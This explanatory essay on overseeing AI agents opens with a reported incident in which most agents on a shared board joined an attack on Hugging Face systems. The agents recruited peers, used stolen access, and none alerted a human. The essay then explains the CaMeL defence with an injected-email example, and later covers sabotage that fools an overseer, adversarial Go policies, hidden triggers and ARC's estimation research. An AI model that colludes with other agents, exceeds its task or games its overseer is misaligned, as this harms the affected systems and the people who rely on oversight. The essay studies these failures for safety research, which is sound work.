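At first, about 20% of the agents on the board took part in the attack. After one agent showed that the attack worked, the share rose above 90%. METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of these joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly.

METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Many gave several reasons: 97 hoped to learn about the scoring system, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Most apparently joined without being told to, because they had learned that the attack was working. The labels are rough, since METR had no time to check them closely.

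The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but took the conduct of other copies as a reason to go along, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Agents also persuaded one another to take on group experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. Recruiters therefore looked for agents with little time left. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise for the sake of hundreds of others. The first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in, but METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

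About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, and METR does not directly explain why. Agents came and went over several days, and the vast majority of those using the board on the afternoon of 11 July were taking part, so many of the 500 had probably stopped using it before the attack began. METR describes one clear refusal, by an agent that saw another's uploads, judged them malicious and decided to stay away. A second agent kept using stolen access but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

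The group could also enforce a rule when an agent proposed one. One agent asked the board to approve or veto an email to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first agent complied. But no agent vetoed the attack itself. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. The attack largely subsided early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because an outside process ended them.

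A majority vote among these agents would not have protected the system, because more than 90% of those present took part. No outsider had planted the messages that drew them in. According to CyberScoop's summary, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the behaviour back to May, more than two months earlier, and describes the incident as much as a failure of alignment as of security.

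METR studied only agents that had used the board, so it can't say how similar agents behaved without the board. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read more than a thousand very long records, and it reports that this help was often unreliable. The counts of agents and messages are better supported than the account of the agents' motives.

Towards the end, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys and signed 429 messages so that others could check who had sent them. One agent considered checking a message's signature but apparently didn't, and acted on the message anyway. A valid signature shows who wrote a message, but not whether anyone should follow its instructions.

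### A plan written before the email is opened

Unlike the agents in July, which were reading messages from copies of themselves, an agent that handles email reads messages from anyone. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone hides in such text, hoping the agent will obey it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes a defence called CaMeL, which divides the work so that no model both reads untrusted text and decides what to do.

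A planning model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A reading model handles emails, web pages and files. It has no tools and must answer each question with a value of a stated type, such as a date or a number. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It records where every value came from and checks that record against a set of policies before it lets a tool act.

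Suppose a user writes: "Find the meeting date in Priya's latest email and send it to Tom." The planning model produces something like this:

1. Fetch the latest email from Priya and call it *message*.
2. Ask the reading model for the meeting date in *message*, as a date, and call it *day*.
3. Send *day* to Tom.

Suppose someone has got into Priya's account, and her email says the meeting is on 4 March and then tells any assistant reading it to send its reply to Mallory instead. An ordinary agent that reads this text can also send mail, so it may obey. In CaMeL, the planning model chose Tom as the recipient before the email was opened, and it never sees the text. The reading model might be fooled, but it can't send anything, and the interpreter would reject Mallory's address because it isn't a date. The reading model could still return the wrong date.

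The problem is harder if the user asks CaMeL to send the budget to whoever Priya names in her email, because the recipient then has to come from the untrusted text. The reading model returns Mallory's address, which passes the type check because it is a valid address. CaMeL therefore has to rely on its record of where the address came from.

| Value | Where it came from | Use in the plan |
|---|---|---|
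| *budget* | The user's private files | Attachment |
| *recipient* | Priya's email, through the reading model | Address |

A policy might let the program send private files only to people the user has named or already shares them with. Mallory is in neither group, so the interpreter blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm. If the program joins two values or calculates one from another, the result must carry the origin labels of every value used. Otherwise, an attacker could remove a label by passing a value through an extra step.

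*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using CaMeL in companies, compares it with more familiar defences. A sandbox limits which programs an agent may use, but if it allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out secrets in a message that looks normal. Filters that search for suspicious wording can miss an attack worded in a new way. CaMeL's checks depend on where the data came from and what the program is about to do with it, so the wording of the attack matters much less.

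Tracking origins also addresses part of Langlois's objection to meta-execution, that well-behaved agents might carry out an attacker's program one harmless step at a time. CaMeL takes steps only from the planning model and treats text from an email as data, whatever it says. Unlike meta-execution, CaMeL lets one model read the whole email. It restricts what that model can output and how the output may be used, rather than what the model reads. A translator can therefore see the whole sentence and use her full skill, as long as no agent that can act treats her translation as instructions.

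### How much a reply can carry

A reply's data type limits how much information an attacker can send through it. A choice among N values carries at most log₂ N bits, as in consensus sampling.

| Reply | Possible values | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of 16 labels | 16 | 4 |
| A day in a given year | 365 | 8.5 |
| A whole number below a million | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 characters of free text | 95¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 6,570 |

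The last row assumes the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard. Normal English carries less information per character, but an attacker doesn't have to write normal English. Even the 47-character message that opened the main board in July could carry about 300 bits, whereas Christiano felt safe with an overseer that reads about 27 bits.

The first four replies in the table are safer because they all stay below 27 bits and because whoever writes the plan also chooses the labels. An attacker can affect which label comes back but can't add a new one, and it is hard to fit a persuasive argument into labels such as "invoice", "complaint" or "other". The limit has to cover everything an agent reads, not just each reply. A program that sorts 500 emails under 16 labels can return up to 2,000 bits, which is no longer a small input for an agent that reads the whole list.

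A type called "text" hardly restricts what a value can contain, but CaMeL can often handle free text without requiring any model with tools to read it. The program can refer to a summary by the name *summary* and save it to a file, much as an agent in meta-execution passes on a pointer without following it. The danger returns if another agent later reads the file, so the label saying that the text came from an untrusted email must stay attached to it.

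Information can also get through in ways the types don't show. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted version of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that even this version is too permissive. Python lets a program decide types while it is running, jump to other code when an error occurs, and inspect its own workings, which makes it hard to establish in advance where information can flow. For example, if an odd value in an email makes one step fail and the program then takes a different path, the email's author has influenced which steps run, even though no reply carried an instruction. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simple, explicit conditions and loops that can't run forever.

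### False values and plans that depend on reading

A limit in bits restricts how many messages an attacker can choose between, but not how much harm the worst one can do. If the program relies on a yes-or-no answer to check whether a payment is genuine, that one bit can cost the user the whole sum. Similarly, an email can give an invoice total of £48,000 when the real figure is £4,800. A policy based on where data came from treats the two totals alike, because either figure would be a number from the same email.

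This requires a different remedy, such as having the program compare the total with the original order or ask the user to approve any payment above a certain size. If several independent documents give the same fact, reading each one separately and taking a vote can outweigh one false document, as in RobustRAG. None of this helps if the figure appears only in the email.

Some tasks can't be planned without reading the untrusted text. If the user says "do what Priya asks in her email", the steps depend on the email, which the planning model doesn't see. The planning model could list 16 permitted actions and let the reading model pick one. That would limit the email's author to four bits of influence over the plan, but the author could still get the most harmful action on the list chosen. If Priya asks for something that isn't on the list, the system has to refuse, ask the user, or show the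 email to the planning model and give up the protection.

Such tasks are common. Kim, Gu and colleagues chose all six of their task sets because later actions depend on what the agent learns earlier. For example, a programmer fixing a bug reads an error message and then decides which file to open. A plan with branches can cover some of this, but nobody can write a branch for every error message in advance. A fixed plan therefore reduces task completion most on the open-ended work that people most want agents to do.

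The policies also take work to write, because somebody has to decide who may receive which files and which values may be used as an address. If the rules are strict, the system keeps interrupting the user for approval, and the user may start approving actions without reading them, including one that uses Mallory's address. A summary of an email can also repeat the attacker's lie to the user. And CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if the user pastes a stranger's message into it, the planning model reads that message as trusted text too.

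CaMeL also relies on the planning model to do what the user asked. In July, the trouble began with an impossible task from a legitimate source, before the agents had read anything from one another. A planning model with the same tendencies as those agents could write a harmful plan from a clean request. An interpreter could block some of the plan's steps, but only those that went through it, and the agents in July communicated mostly through a channel that nobody had meant them to have.

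## Whether training keeps the gain: faulty overseers and Go programs

CaMeL uses an existing model as its planner and inherits whatever behavior that model learned in training. Christiano's plan must train a new model in every round on the previous group's work. Even if the group votes well and reads only short questions, the new model may have weaknesses that no member of the group had.

### Why the group has to become one model

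If a decision takes ten calls and three copies make each of them, one round of amplification multiplies the work by 30. If every agent in the group is itself such a group, and so on for six rounds, one question takes 30⁶ calls, or 729 million. Distillation avoids this growth by training a model after each round to give the group's answers in a single call, so the next round needs only 30 calls to that model.

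Christiano can hardly skip distillation, because even a single round without it is too slow by his own standard. In an exchange with Yudkowsky that MIRI published, he agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and added that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom an approach.

Security amplification removes only the weaknesses that a model inherits from its human overseer. It can't help where the model is unable to represent or learn secure behavior, so the trained model is at best as secure as the method that trained it.

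For example, suppose flattery in a letter sways the original overseer, but a group of its copies that splits up each letter resists it. A model trained on the group's answers may learn to resist flattery too. But if every flattering letter in training was in English, the model might respond to one in Finnish in a way that neither the overseer nor the group would. More rounds of splitting letters won't fix this if training never includes flattering letters in Finnish.

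### Imitations that are almost exact

Yudkowsky saw exact imitation of people as the most promising part of Christiano's plan. His example was a program that solves Rubik's cubes. Anyone can check that such a program works, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. A system trained only to pass the check might produce a program with or without such hidden behavior. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person has only that person's properties, so it would not add the hidden signal.

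He then asked how quickly this protection disappears as the imitation becomes less exact. If the copy is the same person but slightly less clever, most of the protection remains. But a copy that merely passes for that person in conversation could have any property that people can't detect. This is possible even if its outputs differ only slightly from the original's on average, because a clever adversary can do a lot of damage with a small change.

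Yudkowsky also didn't think that an exact copy would be easier to build than a very capable AI. A Go program that imitates the nineteenth-century master Shusaku so well that scholars can't tell the difference is harder to build than one that beats him, because the imitator needs all of Shusaku's abilities and must also make his particular kinds of mistakes. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to imitate people this well would already be dangerous, and that someone would have to trust it before the plan could begin.

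Christiano had once suggested training many predictors and discarding any that deviated from what real people did. Yudkowsky estimated the cost. Imagine a group that exchanges a quadrillion messages, of which a billion give an adversary an opening. A dishonest predictor replaces each of those billion with a harmful message one time in a million, so about a thousand harmful messages get through. To do this, it has to take a millionth of the probability away from the honest answers. Each comparison with a real person therefore lowers its odds by a factor of only 0.999999, and after N comparisons the factor is

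(1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ ≈ e^(−N/1,000,000).

Reaching odds of a thousand to one takes about seven million comparisons. If each comparison takes a person a day of thought, the total is about 19,000 years of work. Yudkowsky doubled the figure because, among a million predictors, some dishonest ones would get lucky.

Christiano thought a cleverer method could work with a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad predictor, but he had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors for other reasons. His main reply was that he didn't rely on exact imitation, which he considered implausible. He hoped to solve two other problems. The first, informed oversight, is to give a smarter overseer enough access to a weaker model's internal workings so that it can notice when an action has a harmful side effect. The second is to find situations where a model is especially likely to behave badly, or to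 show that there are none. An imperfect imitation could then make many mistakes without pursuing harmful aims. He told Yudkowsky that if either problem proved impossible to solve, he would be largely convinced the plan was doomed.

### A student more reliable than its teacher

Distillation can also remove errors. Richard Möhn, an independent researcher in Japan, began a project in 2019 to find out when it does, and whether training can keep amplification reliable without a separate voting step.

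Möhn adapted the code that Christiano and colleagues had used for their toy problems and added a way to deliberately make the overseer fail. The overseer here is the amplified group, a stand-in for the human that consults the model being trained. He trained a very small model on permutation powering, the task of finding where an item ends up after repeated shuffles. Without added failures, the model took about 4,000 training steps to approach 100% accuracy, or roughly 25 minutes on an ordinary computer.

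The trained model became more reliable than the overseer that taught it. Möhn called this result encouraging. He wrote that his other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his own mistakes.

A model can become more accurate than the overseer that trains it. Suppose an item can end up in any of 64 positions, and the overseer gives the right one 90% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. Each wrong position then appears in only about 0.16% of the training examples for that question. A model that learns these frequencies and gives the most common answer will always be right, because training has in effect taken a vote over many examples. But if the model chooses answers at random according to the frequencies it learned, it will be wrong 10% of the time, as often as the overseer.

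As with any vote, this doesn't correct mistakes that the overseer makes every time. Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, for example, have learned to reproduce programmers' habitual bugs.

Larger models show a related effect. EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from the much smaller Qwen1.5 0.5B, and the student consistently did better than its supervisor across 21 sets of language tasks. The group tried several changes to the training method, but most didn't help. The student's advantage may come partly from knowledge it gained in earlier training, whereas Möhn's tiny model started with no such knowledge. Neither experiment included a supervisor whose errors were meant to mislead the student.

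Möhn had planned to repeat his tests with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of example answers. According to his post *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Christiano funded him for nine months, two other funders turned him down, and he left the field. His only published report of experiments covers a tiny model on easy tasks, so it doesn't settle whether large systems can do without a voting step.

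### Scores instead of examples

The better the group gets, the more likely it is to solve tasks by methods that a model imitating it can't carry out. A beginner who copies the first moves of a master's attack in Go but can't continue it may end up worse off than if he had played a simple move. Reinforcement learning lets the model look for an approach that works at its own level, and the overseer only has to score the result.

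Christiano also argued that scores make random overseer failures much less harmful. Let R(a) be the proper reward for action a, between 0 and 1, and suppose the overseer fails with probability ε and then gives some other average reward F(a). The average reward that the model receives is

R′(a) = (1 − ε)R(a) + εF(a).

This differs from R(a) by at most ε, so if the overseer fails 1% of the time, the expected reward for any action changes by at most 0.01. A model that chooses the action with the highest R′ loses at most ε/(1 − ε) of the proper reward, which is about 0.01 here. By contrast, a model that perfectly imitates the overseer will sabotage 1% of its answers if the overseer does.

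The argument assumes that the overseer is equally likely to fail whatever the model does. The table adds an answer that fools the overseer every time.

| Answer | Proper reward | Overseer fails | Average reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.95 | 1% of the time, scoring it 0 | 0.94 |
| Obvious sabotage | 0 | 1% of the time, scoring it 1 | 0.01 |
| Sabotage that always fools the overseer | 0 | Every time, scoring it 1 | 1 |

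If the third kind of answer is rare, the overseer may still have a failure rate of about 1% on the answers it ordinarily evaluates. But training reinforces whatever earns the highest reward, so a model that comes across this kind of answer will learn to give it. The bound can also be too loose when the harm is subtle. If the correct reward for a slightly sabotaged answer is only 0.005 below that for a good one, a shift of 0.01 can rank the sabotaged answer higher.

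The model doesn't need to intend any of this. It might develop a line of thought on an unrelated subject that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer, and training would reinforce that line of thought because it scores well. An overseer that inspects the model's reasoning for signs of an attack would then find none. One proposed remedy is for the overseer to compare successive versions of the model and go back to the last one without the fault. This assumes training proceeds in small steps, and a more sophisticated training method might make larger jumps. Otherwise, the hope is that security amplification makes such flaws too hard for training to find.

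### How a Go program learns

Programs in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, have gone through many more rounds of amplification and distillation than any system for answering questions. As in AlphaGo Zero, the amplification step is searching with the network, and the distillation step is training the network to predict the moves the search selects. The network also learns to estimate who will win from a given position, using the final results of the games.

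Yudkowsky argued that this process depends on the final results to stay on course. He imagined a network that plays better Go the longer it runs, up to a limit. A second network learns to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, then continues from there, and so on. Without a score from outside, the system can't detect whether it is still improving, and it can't go beyond the point where its own judgments stop changing. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he didn't see this as a serious objection because he expected people's answers to become good enough eventually.

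Go programs do have an outside score, so if they still contain serious weaknesses after training, nobody can blame a vague or mistaken standard.

### Beating a superhuman program

KataGo, an open-source program of this kind, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could use KataGo's own network to predict its replies when choosing moves. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

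The opponent won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go well. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then slowly surrounded the ring. In Go, a player captures stones by filling all the empty points next to them, and KataGo apparently failed to detect the danger to its ring until it was too late to save it. Human experts learned the method from the opponent's games and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently, without a computer's help. The opponent also won some games, though far fewer, against other programs it had never trained against.

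More search helped, but the opponent still won roughly seven games in ten when KataGo examined about ten million positions for each move, far more than it needs to beat any human. This is probably because the same network judges the position at the end of every branch of the search. If it wrongly rates the ring as almost certainly safe, it will make the same mistake in thousands of related positions, and the search will rarely explore the moves that would save the stones. Extra calls to a faulty judge help only when the search goes deep enough to reach a position that the judge evaluates correctly.

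Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*:

- KataGo's developers had added hand-made positions containing the ring attack to its training.
- The researchers alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to beat them.
- They also trained a program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from the one that KataGo uses.

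Some of these defences worked well against known attacks. But when the team trained a new attacker against each defended program, the new attackers won at least roughly four games in five. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular examples but not the general principle. Changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness either.

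### From Go programs to overseers

KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so the weakness is hard to trace to a human teacher. The ring attack is therefore a good example of the weaknesses that Christiano said security amplification would leave behind. It also shows that a program can train for many rounds against a capable opponent, play very well on average, and still play badly in some positions. Self-play probably produced few of the strange positions that the attacker used.

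The evidence is weaker as a test of Christiano's whole plan. KataGo has no mechanism to keep an attack from reaching the network, which receives the entire board at every call. A group of low-bandwidth agents might break a position into smaller questions, such as how many empty points lie next to a chain of stones. A simple count would have revealed that the ring was in danger. Nobody has shown that a model trained on such a group's answers would keep that advantage.

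The attackers could also play as many games as they liked against an unchanging copy of the Go program and look up its likely replies. An outsider who emails a company's AI usually can't do that, but a training process can, because it gets the overseer's score for every attempt and reinforces whatever scores well. In that respect, the Go experiments are more like training a model against a fixed overseer than like an attack by an outsider.

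Some differences favor the overseer. KataGo must choose a move, and it fails if one bad move loses the game. An overseer can decline to approve an answer it doesn't understand, or call in more agents. If the trained model only has to avoid serious harm, it may meet that standard even when it can't give a good answer.

### Acceptable behaviour on every input

Christiano makes this lower standard explicit in *Two guarantees* (2018). The first guarantee is that the AI performs well on average over some distribution of inputs, and the second is that it never does anything actively malicious, whatever the input. The inductive argument behind amplification works only if amplification and distillation each preserve both guarantees.

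Good average performance is enough when people can recover from each mistake. If a translation model does badly on a new dialect, its developers can collect examples and retrain it, and over time the number of mistakes stays small compared with the amount of work. But developers can't recover this way if a mistake disables the process that would have corrected it. For a mistake like that, a failure rate of one in a billion is still too high if the system makes ten billion calls.

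A model can meet the second guarantee and still say that it doesn't know, misread the question or give a useless answer on any number of strange inputs. Christiano hopes that a model can learn to meet the guarantee without becoming much larger than one that merely does the task well, but how much larger it would have to be is an open question. Others have argued that a model might spend 99% of its effort behaving well and 1% checking for a sign that it is no longer in training, and that only a complete understanding of the model would reveal the checking.

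Christiano hoped that one or more of interpretability, verification and adversarial training would be enough. Interpretability means examining a model's internal workings for signs of dangerous reasoning. Verification means proving something about whole ranges of inputs at once, instead of testing them one at a time. Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make the model fail and adding them to the training examples. The search must be much more likely to find a harmful input than the outside world is. Christiano would therefore give the searcher advantages that an outside attacker lacks, such as access to the model's internals, or the easier task of finding inputs on which the model's reasoning looks at all suspicious.

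The 2022 paper *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* tested what adversarial training could achieve with the language models of the time. One model continued short stories, and a second, the filter, had to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors looked for injuries that the filter would miss, sometimes using a tool that suggested changes to the text. The researchers then trained the filter on the injuries it had missed.

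| | Time to find a failure before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The filter did as well as before on ordinary text. Doubling the time needed to find a failure is the kind of gain Christiano wanted from each round of security amplification. But the experiment showed the gain only for the kinds of attack the filter had trained on, and the later Go results give reason to doubt that it would carry over to new ones. Even after training, a contractor with the tool could find a failure in less than half an hour.

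### Forecasting failures from their early signs

A developer who can't rule out failures might still estimate how common they will be. A test that finds no failures shows only that they are rare among inputs like those tested, as with Christiano's sample of 10⁸ queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from each test by estimating the probability that the model would misbehave on a query, instead of recording whether it did. This probability can be far too small for the misbehavior to appear in an ordinary test, but it still varies between queries.

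They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and look at the highest scores in the sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest score grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers can fit a straight line and extend it. Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a score of −3 and that each tenfold increase in queries adds one to the highest score.

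| Queries | Highest score | Chance of misbehavior on the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −3 | 2 in a billion |
| 10,000 | −2 | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | −1 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 37% |

A developer who ran the first thousand queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but the line predicts that misbehavior will be easy to produce once a million people have used the model. The team's forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, across several kinds of behavior, including help with dangerous chemistry.

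The method depends on the trend continuing and on later queries coming from the same source as earlier ones. An attacker who chooses the queries may reach the extreme cases much sooner than the trend predicts. A hidden trigger is a worse problem, because if a model behaves badly only after a particular password, and nothing close to the password makes bad behavior more likely, the sample contains no trend to extrapolate.

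### Estimating behaviour without relying on samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is trying to avoid this dependence on samples. One of its researchers, giving his own view of the current plan, says ARC wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior from the model's structure, even if no one has ever seen the model behave that way. Developers could then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

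The rule behind this work is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. The researcher illustrates it by asking whether more whole numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of +40.

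The usual method divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04 for all the numbers. ARC's alternative assumes that the two kinds are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. The unchecked numbers then add zero to the estimated total, so ARC's method divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000004. Mathematicians have proved that the two kinds are equally common in the long run, but not that the scores are unrelated in the way this method assumes. If that assumption is false, ARC expects there to be a reason that someone could state and add to the calculation.

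For neural networks, ARC hopes to show that some method of this kind can always match the accuracy of sampling for the same amount of computation, at least on average over networks with random weights. It calls this the Matching Sampling Principle. For one simple type of network, ARC has an algorithm that does better than sampling. The algorithm summarizes the distribution of the inputs with a few statistics, such as the mean and variance, and calculates how each layer changes them.

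Trained networks are far from random, so an estimator would also need to know what structure training has put into them. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in the same way, no inspection of the finished network would reveal it. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each new structure as it forms.

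ARC's approach runs into a problem that also affects groups of corrigible agents. A network can deceive people even though no single neuron can, because deception depends on how the parts interact, so examining neurons one at a time can't show that the network is honest. ARC wants to divide a network into simple pieces that can't combine to produce a bad result. It tries to do this by building its estimates from terms that have no known correlation with one another. Christiano has no comparable test for the pieces of an amplified system, where agents constantly read one another's answers.

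Much of the plan is still missing. ARC has no realistic example of learned structure that it fully understands, and its researcher writes that continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag". It has spent little time on real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, which don't follow a simple mathematical distribution. ARC is willing to learn about those inputs from samples because they haven't been optimized to fool anyone, as the model may have been during training. The estimator also needs a precise definition of the behavior it estimates, which the researcher considers the most neglected part of the work. A definition based on user approval would have to distinguish an AI that improves the world from one that only persuades its users that it has.
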